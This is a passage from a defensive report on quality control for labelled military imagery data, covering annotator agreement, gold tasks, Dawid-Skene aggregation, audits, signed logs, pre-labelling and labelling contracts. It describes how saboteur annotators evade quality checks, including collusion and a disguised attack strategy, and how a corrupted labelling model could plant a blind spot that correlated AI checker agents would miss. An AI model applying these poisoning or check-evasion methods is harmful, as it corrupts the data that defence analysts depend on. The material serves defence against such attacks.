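Here p_o is the share of objects on which the two annotators agree. The chance agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as many times as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

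Suppose annotators A and B label the same 100 vehicles.

| | B: "truck" | B: "launcher" |
|---|---|---|
| A: "truck" | 90 | 5 |
| A: "launcher" | 5 | 0 |

The two labellers agree on 90 of the 100 objects, so p_o is 0.90. Each uses "truck" 95 times and "launcher" five times, so p_e is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. The labellers never agree on a launcher, which can't be seen from the 90 per cent figure. If they had agreed on five launchers and 85 trucks, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.44.

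A manager should calculate kappa for launchers against everything else, because two annotators could disagree about all 200 launchers in a dataset of a million objects and lower their overall agreement by only 0.02 percentage points. A high kappa does not show that the labels are right. Two annotators agree perfectly if they collude, or if they both follow a bad rule, such as labelling every launcher under netting "truck".

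Low agreement is still a useful warning. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinion on Reddit, eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled each post. The researchers expected an agreement score of about 0.80, but the first two batches of 1,000 posts scored 0.75 and 0.71. When they checked the labels, they found that several prolific workers had not been reading the posts. These workers had passed the usual filter, an approval rate of at least 98 per cent on at least 1,000 tasks. A high approval rate is weaker evidence of good work than it seems, because many customers are reluctant to reject bad work when workers may retaliate on review sites.

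The researchers then calculated how often each worker matched the majority of the other seven. They removed the labels of anyone who matched less than 25 per cent of the time, and later admitted only workers who had matched at least half the time on 20 or more posts. This filter removes people who click at random, but it would not remove an annotator who labelled 10,000 objects and lied about the two launchers among them, because two lies change that person's score by 0.02 percentage points.

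### Gold tasks

A gold task has a known answer, and the vendor mixes it in with ordinary work. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), a paper on a dataset of kitchen videos, describes how one commercial vendor, Hive, checked its workers. They first had to score at least 80 per cent on an entry test. Hive then gave them gold tasks as they worked, usually clear-cut cases meant to catch guesswork, and dismissed those who did badly. It also combined several people's answers.

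If an annotator gets a share c of tasks wrong at random, the chance of answering all g gold tasks correctly is (1 − c)^g. Someone who is wrong on a fifth of tasks has a 1.2 per cent chance of answering 20 gold tasks correctly. But an honest annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time has only a 12 per cent chance, so vendors have to tolerate some wrong answers.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold tasks should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. In the running example, someone who labels 100 image squares labels about 10,000 objects and should therefore get 100 gold tasks. If the vendor picks those at random from the dataset, there is only a 2 per cent chance that any of them is a launcher, so a saboteur who lies only about launchers would almost certainly pass.

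The vendor could deliberately include ten launchers in the gold tasks. A saboteur who mislabels 30 per cent of launchers would have a 2.8 per cent chance of labelling all ten correctly. However, someone labelling 100 random squares would normally see about two launchers, so ten more might reveal the test. A saboteur could also pass clear-cut gold tasks by labelling launchers in the open correctly and mislabelling only those under netting, where a mistake is excusable.

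Annotators can defeat gold tasks more easily by working together. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that colluding workers can exploit the small size of the gold set. Experts have to prepare each gold task, so vendors tend to reuse them, and workers can compare the images they were given to look for repeats. Once they know which tasks are gold, they can answer those honestly and mislabel the rest.

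Vendors can make reused gold tasks harder to spot. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes earlier research in which software generated new gold tasks from data that people had already labelled, with manual audits to guide the changes. For military images, the agency could also ask experts with security clearance to label a few new launchers for each batch. Both remedies depend on the gold answers being right. If the experts misread the netted launchers, the vendor will penalise the annotators who labelled them correctly.

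### Estimating each annotator's errors

In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, without any known answers. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets out the version for two classes. If the classes are launcher and truck, each annotator has a probability α of labelling a launcher correctly and a probability β of labelling a truck correctly, and p is the share of all objects that are launchers.

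Suppose three annotators label ten vehicles. A and B each make one mistake. C is a saboteur who always gives the wrong answer.

| Vehicles | A | B | C | Majority | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | launcher | launcher | truck | launcher | launcher |
| 5 | truck | launcher | truck | truck | launcher |
| 6 to 9 | truck | truck | launcher | truck | truck |
| 10 | truck | launcher | launcher | launcher | truck |

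The calculation starts by treating the majority answers as true. Vehicles 1 to 4 and vehicle 10 are then launchers and the other five are trucks, so p is 0.5. A labelled four of the five launchers "launcher" and all five trucks "truck", so A has α = 0.8 and β = 1. B has α = 1 and β = 0.8. C agreed with the majority on only one launcher and one truck, so C has α = 0.2 and β = 0.2.

Next, the calculation uses these rates to work out how likely each vehicle is to be a launcher. For vehicle 5, A answered "truck", B "launcher" and C "truck". The probability that a vehicle is a launcher and gets these answers is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) × 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08. The probability that it is a truck and gets them is 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.8) × 0.2 = 0.02. The chance that vehicle 5 is a launcher is therefore 0.08/(0.08 + 0.02), or 80 per cent, although the majority called it a truck. By the same arithmetic, vehicle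 10 now has only a 20 per cent chance of being a launcher.

The two steps then repeat, using the new probabilities instead of the majority answers. C's rates drop from 0.2 to 0.04. Because C is so reliably wrong, C's answers become good evidence for the opposite label, and the chance that vehicle 5 is a launcher rises to 96 per cent and then to 99.2 per cent. The method ends up labelling all ten vehicles correctly, compared with eight for the majority vote.

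The method can also get every label backwards. The same votes would be equally likely if every launcher were really a truck and every truck a launcher, with C honest and A and B usually wrong. The calculation avoids this reversed answer only because it starts from the majority vote, so it needs most of the votes to be honest.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method with 12 simulated annotators, two of them adversarial. The table gives the share of items each method labelled correctly.

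| Labels per item | Majority vote | Vote weighted by reliability | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.2 per cent | 81.2 per cent | 88.2 per cent |
| 5 | 87.3 per cent | 88.1 per cent | 94.4 per cent |
| 7 | 91.0 per cent | 93.2 per cent | 97.0 per cent |

When the researchers replaced the two adversaries with mediocre but honest annotators, the majority vote of three annotators was right 85.4 per cent of the time and Dawid-Skene was right 88.7 per cent of the time. The adversaries had therefore lowered the accuracy of the majority vote by about four percentage points and that of Dawid-Skene by about half a point.

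Other tests had similar results. In *STABLEVAL* (2026), which studied human judgements of AI systems, majority voting got much worse when up to 40 per cent of annotators were adversarial, while Dawid-Skene kept the lowest error. The systems' rankings hardly changed, so a buyer who looked only at rankings might not have noticed the adversaries. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) found that two related probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35 per cent of workers were adversaries, though their results varied more from run to run. A weighted vote did worst of the five methods tested, and fell below a plain majority vote once adversaries made up about 30 per cent of workers.

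All these adversaries were fairly crude, because they did not build up a good record before lying. Miao and colleagues designed a cleverer attack, in which malicious workers agree with the honest ones on items where they could not change the result and lie where the vote is close. On three real sets of crowd labels, this changed more of the final answers than lying all the time or answering at random. The Dawid-Skene method also rated the disguised attackers as highly reliable, which gave their lies more weight. In the main tests, the attackers could see everyone else's labels. When they could see only some, the attack still beat the cruder ones, but by less.

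An annotator who deliberately mislabels launchers has this disguise by default, since nearly all of the job is cars and buildings. The method could detect a low α for launchers, but only if the annotator had labelled enough of them, and two is far too few. Someone who labelled all 200 launchers and called 60 of them trucks would stand out against colleagues who correctly identified 90 per cent, provided those colleagues had labelled the same objects.

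Researchers have tried to deal with collusion more directly. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) first sorts annotators into an honest group and an adversarial one, then combines all the adversaries' answers into a single answer before the final count. If the sorting worked, thirty accounts controlled by one person would count as one annotator. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested a vote that corrects for how likely each worker was to label a given item. It performed better than a plain majority vote against simulated spammers and colluders. But the simulated workers labelled every item, and the correction gives less weight to workers who do that, so it might not work as well against colluders who labelled a normal number of items.

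Dawid-Skene also treats all launchers as equally hard to recognise. Wullschleger and colleagues borrowed a remedy from exam design, where the simplest model makes the chance of a right answer depend on the person's ability θ minus the question's difficulty β:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

Models of this family gave the best labels on four of the six datasets, though by small margins. They estimated labellers' ability well on five of the six, and item difficulty less consistently. In principle, difficulty estimates could help an investigator. Inexperience could explain why a labeller misses launchers under netting, but it is a less likely explanation if they recognise those and miss launchers in the open.

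### Software that flags suspect labels

Software can look for errors even when only one person has labelled each object. A common method is to divide the dataset into five parts, train a model on four of them and have it predict the labels in the fifth. The software repeats this until every object has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it, then flags the objects whose label strongly conflicts with the prediction.

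Northcutt and colleagues looked for errors in standard test sets using a version that sets a separate threshold for each class. The threshold for "launcher" is the average probability of "launcher" that the model gives to objects labelled "launcher". If that average is 0.7 and an object labelled "truck" gets 0.8 for "launcher", the software flags the object.

The model was trained on the same labels it is checking. If a saboteur's 60 false labels are spread across launchers of every kind, the model will have trained on more correct examples than false ones and may flag many of the false labels. But if the 60 cover every launcher under netting, the model's predictions will match the false labels.

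Software also misses many ordinary mistakes. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) tested several methods on the pedestrian labels in the KITTI street scenes and used crowd workers to check each suspected error. This recovered hundreds of errors with far less work than relabelling the images, but even the best methods missed up to 66 per cent of errors. At that rate, about 40 of the 60 false launcher labels would remain.

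Someone still has to check the labels that the software flags. If annotators accidentally mislabel 1 per cent of a million objects, the dataset has 10,000 such errors, and the software will also flag some correct labels. Reviewers who worked through the list in random order could take weeks to reach a mislabelled launcher. They should begin with objects labelled "truck" that the model identifies as possible launchers.

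### Reviewers and audits

Many projects have a second person check the labels. In the disaster-damage project that Manzini and colleagues studied, one reviewer inspected every image tile and could approve, correct or reject its labels. A committee then checked the results and still changed 7 per cent of the labels for drone images, 14 per cent for images from crewed aircraft and 21 per cent for satellite images.

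Most of the problems came from labels that reviewers had left unchanged. When a reviewer had changed a satellite label, the committee kept the reviewer's version 77 per cent of the time. But it changed a fifth of the satellite labels that reviewers had not changed. Some of those changes may have come from the software that rejoined buildings split between tiles, because it kept the highest damage grade when the pieces differed. Even so, a reviewer who expects most labels to be right may approve a plausible "truck" label without much thought.

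Checking everything is expensive, so agencies often audit a sample. If a share f of the labels is bad and an auditor checks n labels at random, the chance of finding at least one bad label is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 60 of a million labels are false launcher labels, an auditor who checks 1,000 has a 5.8 per cent chance of finding any of them. For xBD, a satellite dataset of damaged buildings that Manzini and colleagues describe, experts audited a random 4 per cent of the labels after a basic check of all of them. If auditors checked the same share of the million labels, they would check 40,000 and have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 60. On average, they would find two or three, among about 400 honest mistakes.

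An auditor who could check 50 of the 200 real launchers at random would do far better, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of missing all 60 bad labels. But the auditor cannot get a list of the real launchers from the dataset, because the saboteur has labelled 60 of them "truck". Someone who checks only the objects labelled "launcher" will see 140 correct labels and none of the 60 bad ones.

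The list has to come from elsewhere. The agency might already know from other intelligence where some of the launchers were. It could also plant images of known launchers in the order before sending it out, or have cleared experts search some squares from scratch. If it has none of these, it can audit the objects labelled "truck". If there are 50,000 of them, checking 1,000 gives a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden launcher. If the auditor finds none, the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number checked, or 0.3 per cent, so as many as 150 launchers could still be among the trucks.

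An auditor cannot tell from one false label why it is false. If a launcher is labelled "truck", the auditor should review the other vehicle labels that the same person made or approved, and see whether the errors all run in one direction.

### How xView combined its checks

In the first of xView's three stages of review, Lam and colleagues had the annotators take turns checking one another's work for wrong classes, duplicate boxes, and boxes of the wrong size or orientation. This also trained the annotators by showing them other people's mistakes.

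Supervisors then looked for problems such as duplicates, invalid labels, boxes outside the image, empty tiles and squares that the annotators had not finished. Software can find many of these problems without recognizing the objects in the image. When supervisors saw recurring mistakes, they held more training sessions.

In the expert stage, some of the researchers and professional imagery analysts labelled six one-kilometre squares from each batch, then compared the annotators' boxes with their own. A box counted as a match if its overlap with an expert's box reached the usual threshold of 0.5. To pass, a batch needed a precision of at least 0.75 (the share of the annotators' boxes that matched an expert's box) and a recall of at least 0.95 (the share of the experts' objects that the annotators found). Batches that failed went back for repair.

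The recall requirement is the most useful part because it tests for missed objects, which voting and ordinary review tend not to catch. It was also much stricter than the precision requirement, which makes sense for this kind of dataset because a later reviewer can delete a false box more easily than find an object that nobody marked.

Four batches of six squares come to 24 square kilometres, under 2 per cent of the 1,400 that xView covers. That is enough to judge the work on cars and buildings, but not on rare objects. In the running example, where 50 of 10,000 squares contain launchers, 24 random squares would have an 11 per cent chance of including at least one that contains a launcher. A batch could also pass with every launcher mislabelled, because the pass marks covered all the objects together. A military agency could keep this process, add squares that it knows contain launchers,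 and set a separate pass mark for launchers.

### Logs, hashes and signatures

An annotator-level log records who created or changed each label, when, what the label was before, and which version of the schema applied. An agency that finds one false label can use the log to quickly find everything else the same person did. It can also compare people's work, and should look more closely at a reviewer who changes "launcher" to "truck" ten times as often as colleagues with similar images.

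The log is useful only if nobody can change it undetected. The US National Security Agency recommends several tools for this in *AI Data Security*, which it published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. One is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single label changes the code, so an agency that recorded the code on delivery can later check whether its copy has changed.

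A log can chain hashes together, so that each new code depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n).

H is the hash function. If someone alters entry 500, its code and every later code change. A vendor that controls the whole log could still recalculate all the codes, so the agency should regularly save its own copy of the latest code.

A digital signature records who made an entry. Each annotator has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The guidance advises signing the original data, having whoever makes a revision sign it, and keeping a signed database where people can add entries but not change old ones. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails.

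These measures work well against a database administrator who changes "launcher" to "truck" without the annotators' knowledge, one of the more credible threats to a military dataset. The administrator cannot produce an annotator's signature without that annotator's key. But a dishonest annotator can sign a false label with a valid key, and so can a dishonest reviewer who approves or corrects labels. The signature proves that someone with that key approved the label "truck" and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the object was a truck. Similarly, NSA says that content credentials, which are signed records of where a file came from, cannot by themselves show that the content is true.

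A signature does not prove who was at the keyboard. If someone rents out a crowd-platform account with its signing key, the log will still record the account's owner. A badge system and a supervisor make this harder on a company's premises. The log also lists who worked on which military images, so a vendor has to protect it as carefully as the images.

NSA's advice on recognising an attack is better suited to other threats than to false labels. NSA suggests that a slow decline in a model's performance probably comes from changing conditions, while an abrupt change is more likely to come from an attack. A model that has learned false launcher labels fails on those launchers from its first day in use, so the labels cause no later change in performance. NSA does acknowledge that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against.

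### What "95 per cent accurate" tells a buyer

Edwards reported in August 2026 that Enabled Intelligence had maintained an accuracy standard of 95 per cent, the figure it guarantees, but did not explain what the company measures. In DefenseScoop's *Palantir partners with data-labeling startup to improve accuracy of AI models*, the company's chief executive, Peter Kant, stressed the quality of its labels and said that it assigns jobs to employees who know the customer's list of classes and type of data. The article gives no measured error rate.

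The accuracy figure could mean several things. Suppose an image contains 1,000 objects, and annotators box 900 of them and give 95 per cent of those boxes the right class. The company could fairly call its labels 95 per cent accurate, but only 855 of the 1,000 objects would have a correct label. The figure would also change if a loose box counted as an error, or if the company measured accuracy before its reviewers corrected the labels.

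It also matters who decides which labels are correct, since the company's own senior staff may share the annotators' mistakes. The size of the sample limits how precisely anyone can estimate the error rate. If a buyer checks 100 random labels and finds five errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. In the datasets that Wullschleger and colleagues used, ordinary crowd workers averaged 94.9 per cent on the small photographs in CIFAR10H and 65.6 per cent on animals that look alike. A score of 95 per cent would be unremarkable on buildings and cars but excellent on launchers and fuel tankers at 30 centimetres a pixel.

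The guarantee has some value. A vendor that met it on ordinary objects could not be employing many people who click at random, and a buyer could reject a bad batch if the contract defined the measurement. xView's pass mark of 0.75 for precision is more useful to a buyer than the guaranteed 95 per cent, despite being lower, because Lam and colleagues published what counted as a match, who supplied the reference answers and how many squares they checked. In the running example, the agency would need the same details for a test of launchers alone, using launchers that the vendor did not choose.

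## When software does the labelling

Vendors designed checks such as voting and gold tasks for labels that people make from scratch. Many projects now use pre-labelling, in which a model proposes the labels and people accept or correct them. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard workflow for large-scale labelling.

### How pre-labelling works and what it saves

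Suppose the agency in the running example has 10,000 image squares to label. Annotators label 500 of them from scratch, and developers train a model on the result. The model then draws boxes on the next 2,000 squares and gives each box a class and a confidence score. An annotator accepts, moves, reclassifies or deletes each box, and should also search for objects the model missed. The developers add the corrected squares to the training set and train a new model, which proposes labels for the next batch.

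People may not see every label the software proposes. *VILOD* (2025), a thesis on labelling software, explains that developers often use active learning to choose which of the model's outputs a person should review.

The time saved varies widely. In *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026), annotators outlining structures in images of steel saved 78 per cent of their time on average. They saved at least 73 per cent on each of three types of image, including one for which the model's outlines had an average overlap score of only 32 per cent.

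Savings on video were smaller. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 volunteers marked events in surveillance-style footage. With proposals from a model, the average time per video fell 23 per cent, from 190 to 146 seconds. *GAZE* (2025) reports savings of 28 to 32 per cent on videos of one to eight hours.

Labelling the million objects by hand would take about 20,000 hours at the speed that Scale's figures imply. A saving of 23 per cent would reduce that to 15,400 hours, and a saving of 78 per cent to 4,400.

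A buyer should ask how a vendor measured the time its software saves. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a critical review, found that one headline figure came from comparing a measured 34 seconds to correct an outline with an estimated 108 seconds to draw one by hand. Another test involved only two radiologists and ten tumours. Both worked by hand first and with the model a week later, so practice may explain part of the gain.

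### What reviewers let through

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors in digits and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31 per cent of the errors that required understanding the task's rules. A launcher under netting that a model has labelled "truck" is probably one of these harder cases, because the reviewer has to know both the labelling schema and the equipment.

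Participants who had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Labellers face a similar temptation, since accepting a box drawn by software usually takes less work than redrawing it. Participants who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

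Reviewers may also spend their effort on the wrong boxes. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues had 120 people check a model's boxes on street photographs. Participants without guidance tended to adjust boxes that were already well placed and leave those where the model's uncertainty about the edges was highest. Others saw borders coloured by that uncertainty, from blue (low) to red (high). They concentrated on the red boxes and worked about 7 per cent faster, and their boxes' average overlap with the researchers' own rose from 88.3 to 89.0 per cent.

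These colours would not reveal a launcher labelled "truck", because they show uncertainty about a box's position, not its class. They also led people to change fewer of the boxes marked certain. If a vendor used similar colours for classes, reviewers would be less likely to correct launchers that the model had mislabelled with high confidence.

Reviewers can also fail to delete segments that should not be there. In the surveillance test, annotators accepted 24 per cent of the proposed segments unchanged and relabelled about half, but did not delete any. Objects that the model never proposed are probably harder to notice, since there is no box to reject. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025) found that fully automatic labels for street scenes left out small and partly hidden objects.

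Labelling errors that reviewers miss can recur in the next round. Suppose the first model labels every netted launcher "truck" and reviewers correct 31 per cent of them. The other 69 per cent enter the training set as trucks, so "truck" is still the most common label for these objects and the next model will tend to use it again. More rounds will not help while reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors. If they caught 77 per cent, "launcher" would become the more common label and the next model could learn it. Real trucks under netting, which this simple calculation leaves out, would make the error harder to remove.

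### Labelling agents and other defence uses

Sequoia, NGA's main labelling contract, already lets agencies use Enabled Intelligence's own algorithms to detect, track and classify objects, according to Payload's *Enabled Intelligence Bags $708M NGA Contract*.

In August 2026, Enabled Intelligence made Seekr a subcontractor across its national security work, including NGA programmes. Seekr is to build AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) for both labelling and quality checks. Edwards reported that Seekr's president, Rob Clark, promised "high levels of automation across annotation and model building".

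Seekr's *Explainability Starts at the Label* (2026) gives two reasons why automatic labelling has mostly failed in intelligence work. General-purpose software does well on common objects and badly on rare ones, and it usually leaves no record of why it chose a label. Seekr says each of its agents will handle a specific task and type of data, record its decisions and send ambiguous cases to people first. The agents are meant to advise analysts, who make the final decisions.

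How much the analysts decide will depend on what share of the labels they see. Neither Seekr's statement nor Edwards's report gives that share or an error rate for the agents. Sending ambiguous cases to people first is sensible, but an agent that has learned to label netted launchers as trucks may not flag them as ambiguous. The promise to keep the company's 95 per cent accuracy standard doesn't rule out this error, because the labels could meet that standard even if every launcher were mislabelled.

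The two companies also supply each other. In July, they had announced that Enabled Intelligence's labels would feed into Seekr's models (Lagonsin, 2026, *Seekr & Enabled Intelligence tie up on AI data scrutiny*). If those models power the agents that check Enabled Intelligence's work, the agents may have learned the mistakes they are supposed to catch. The companies have not said publicly whether the agents use those models, but NGA could ask them.

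Enabled Intelligence also works inside Foundry, a data platform made by the software company Palantir. Federal customers who build models in Foundry can send data to Enabled Intelligence's analysts, who label it there and return it through the platform, according to DefenseScoop. The software creates and assigns the jobs, but people make the labels. Keeping the work on one platform reduces the number of copies that could leak, but an intruder might find the images, labels and models in the same place.

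The Air Force is looking for software to tag data for its Advanced Battle Management System, a programme for getting information from sensors to the people who need it. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme's team, said companies could help use AI to sort data into categories such as medical, air power and planning, according to *Air Force Col. John Ohlund Seeking a Few Good Contractors* (Host, July 2026). The article describes business opportunities and does not mention a contract. A wrong tag could do harm even if no model is trained on it, for example by preventing a report from reaching the officer who needs it.

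### Annotators who quietly use chatbots

Annotators sometimes use AI without telling the client. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which an estimated 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers used a chatbot to summarise texts. In their own surveys in mid-2025, Xu and Malkin suspected over 80 per cent of participants on Mechanical Turk of using chatbots, but under 10 per cent on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers inferred chatbot use from signs such as pasted text.

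Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had more direct evidence. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and matched them to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1 per cent of the submissions, although 68 per cent of the workers had used it for at least one. Five per cent of the workers made 64 per cent of the assisted submissions.

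These were research studies, not labelling jobs, and the workers may also have used other chatbots. Even so, about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as most labels do. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended answers. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 assisted submissions where the instructions had banned AI and the researchers running the study had decided whether to pay. Those researchers paid for all 60.

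Clients have trouble detecting chatbots too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four had seen answers that they believed came from a chatbot, and 14 of those had noticed very similar answers from different workers. People hired specifically to train AI also use chatbots for their work. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for it.

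Using software does not necessarily make the labels worse. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with 165 crowd workers on text-labelling tasks from published research. The models agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less often. A crowd worker who copied a good model's answers might therefore have produced better labels.

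An agency that pays three annotators for independent opinions gets only one if all three ask the same chatbot. An annotator who uploads an image to a public chatbot also gives the image to the company that runs it. Uploading is difficult from a secure room on a classified network, but easy for someone labelling unclassified images at home.

### Fewer people, but shared errors

Pre-labelling can reduce the number of people who see the data. If the model labels 8,000 of the 10,000 squares with high confidence and the agency accepts those labels, annotators need to see only the other 2,000. However, the model processes all 10,000, so if it runs on another company's servers, that company receives the whole collection. Running the model on the agency's own network avoids this.

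A corrupted model could do far more damage than a dishonest annotator, because it processes the images of all 200 launchers, while most annotators see few or none of them. An attacker who gave the model a blind spot for netting would not need dozens of accounts, and honest reviewers might approve the false labels. A backdoor would be less useful for this purpose, because it would produce false labels only if its trigger appeared in the images. None of the experiments described here tested an attack on a labelling model.

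If the vendor recorded which version of the model proposed each label, the agency can find every label from a faulty version and have people recheck them. Human labellers' mistakes are less consistent than software errors and may be harder to trace.

Adding a second model as a checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose one agent labels objects and another checks them, and each mistakes a share m of launchers for trucks. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both get wrong is

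m² + ρm(1 − m).

If m is 10 per cent and the agents' errors are independent, both would miss the same two of the 200 launchers. With a correlation of 0.6 they would both miss about 13, and with identical errors they would both miss 20, so the checker would add nothing. Two agents built on the same model could make nearly identical errors even if they have different names and instructions. Models from different companies may also share errors if they learned from the same public images.

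Annotators who see the same proposals are not fully independent either. In the surveillance test, annotators' agreement with one another, on a scale like kappa's, rose from 0.62 to 0.67 when they saw the model's proposals, but their agreement with the group's consensus rose only from 0.63 to 0.64. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when annotators have seen the same proposals. An agency that relies on kappa should therefore calculate it from a sample that people labelled without seeing any proposals.

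The agency can also measure over-trust directly by planting false proposals, such as known launchers labelled "truck", and counting how many the reviewers correct. This works like a gold task, but it tests whether reviewers will overrule the model.

### Work that still needs people

The need for people is clearest when new equipment appears. Kant told DefenseScoop that if Houthi fighters began using a new small commercial drone, models built for Maven might not have the right data to recognise it. A detector that searches for objects described in words might find some examples quickly, but someone would still have to realise that the drone is new, decide whether it needs its own class and confirm the first labels.

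The results are less clear for rare classes. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* found that software labelled objects that people had missed in a collection with 1,203 classes, but its accuracy was mixed. An agency could use such software to suggest possible launchers and have experts check every suggestion. It should not treat the lack of a suggestion as evidence that there is no launcher.

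Models are already taking over routine labelling. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues redrew the boxes in a set of street photographs, their detector's uncorrected boxes overlapped the new ones by 86.9 per cent on average, compared with 84.7 per cent for the original published labels. Together with the results on text, this suggests that there will be less work for people who make simple labels from scratch. Neither test used military images, where the classes are harder to distinguish and there are fewer examples to learn from.

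Test sets need human labelling most, because a test set that a model labelled will hide that model's mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) used trained in-house annotators, with some help from models, to relabel ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The crowd workers who relabelled images for Penquitt and colleagues labelled 40 per cent more objects than the original labels had in COCO and 60 per cent more in KITTI, partly because they included areas that the originals ignored.

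People can sometimes test a model's labels with little work. Sehgal and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide which submissions had involved ChatGPT, and had people label 100 of them to check it. The model and the people agreed with a kappa of 0.76. A random sample that small would almost certainly contain no launchers, so the agency's experts would have to find some before they could run a similar check.

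## What contracts and government oversight can require

An agency that wants such checks on every delivery has to put them in the labelling contract. American service contracts usually have two documents for this. The performance work statement describes the results the agency is paying for and sets measurable standards. The quality assurance surveillance plan sets out how officials will inspect the work and what level of quality they will accept. Both definitions come from the Defense Department Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022).

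The detailed terms of Maven's labelling contracts do not appear to be public. An agency could demand all of the terms described here, and NGA may already use some of them.

### Terms a buyer can demand

The agency should receive the annotator-level log along with the labels. If the log stays on the vendor's servers, an investigator who finds a mislabelled launcher two years later will have to request it from a firm that may have lost the contract or deleted the file. The log can list annotators by code number while the vendor's security office keeps the names, so that a stolen copy does not reveal who they are. For pre-labelled data, the log also needs to record which version of the model proposed each label.

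An agency normally has no contract with a subcontractor, so it cannot enforce duties that the subcontractor never accepted. The prime contractor has to copy, or "flow down", the duties into its own agreements. On Sequoia, these would be those with partners such as Vantor and Seekr, and with any staffing firm that supplies annotators. The agency can also require the prime contractor to list every firm and work location, and to ask before adding one. It can then check the list against the rules on clearances and on the countries that section 1692 excludes. A standard duty of this kind already requires defence contractors and subcontractors that hold CUI to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it.

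Rights to the data affect how easily the agency can change supplier. Under the usual federal clauses, a contractor keeps title to the data it produces, and the government gets a licence that may let it give the data to a rival firm. Scale's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office is exempt from most of those clauses, so the two sides could negotiate other rights. Any agreement should cover the labels, every version of the schema, the annotators' instructions and the log, and require a format that other firms' software can read. A licence does not stop the vendor from reusing the labels, so if the agency does not want them in a commercial catalogue or in the vendor's own labelling model, it has to forbid that separately.

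A second firm should label the test set, which in the running example holds 200,000 of the million objects. The first firm would no longer label these objects, so the total number of labels would stay the same, but the agency would have to manage another contract and another firm would see some of the images. The agency should withhold the test labels from the first firm and should itself answer both firms' questions about the schema. Both firms could still follow the same bad rule, so government experts should label the 40 or so launchers in the test set.

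Paying by volume rewards speed. If the agency pays only for labels it accepts, the vendor bears the cost of bad work, but only if the acceptance test catches it. A batch could meet an overall pass mark of 95 per cent even if the launchers in it were mislabelled.

Suppose instead that the agency hides 20 launchers it already knows about in each delivery, and pays only if the vendor labels at least 18 of them correctly. If errors are independent, a vendor that labels 95 per cent of launchers correctly will pass 92 per cent of the time, while one that labels 70 per cent correctly will pass less than 4 per cent of the time. As with gold tasks, some of the 20 must be under netting, and the agency needs new launchers for each delivery.

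If a contract pays a vendor only for accepted work, the vendor might refuse to pay its annotators for rejected work, which would encourage them to guess what the checker wants. The contract can prevent this by requiring the vendor to pay annotators by the hour.

### The price of labelling everything three times

The cost of one safeguard, having three people label every object, is easy to estimate. If each label takes 30 seconds and an annotator earns $21 an hour, the middle of the range Scale advertised in St. Louis, labelling the million objects once takes about 8,300 hours and costs about $175,000 in wages. The table compares this with labelling everything three times, and with a cheaper plan in which two more people label only the objects that the first annotator called trucks. The table assumes that there are 50,000 of these.

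| Plan | Labels | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
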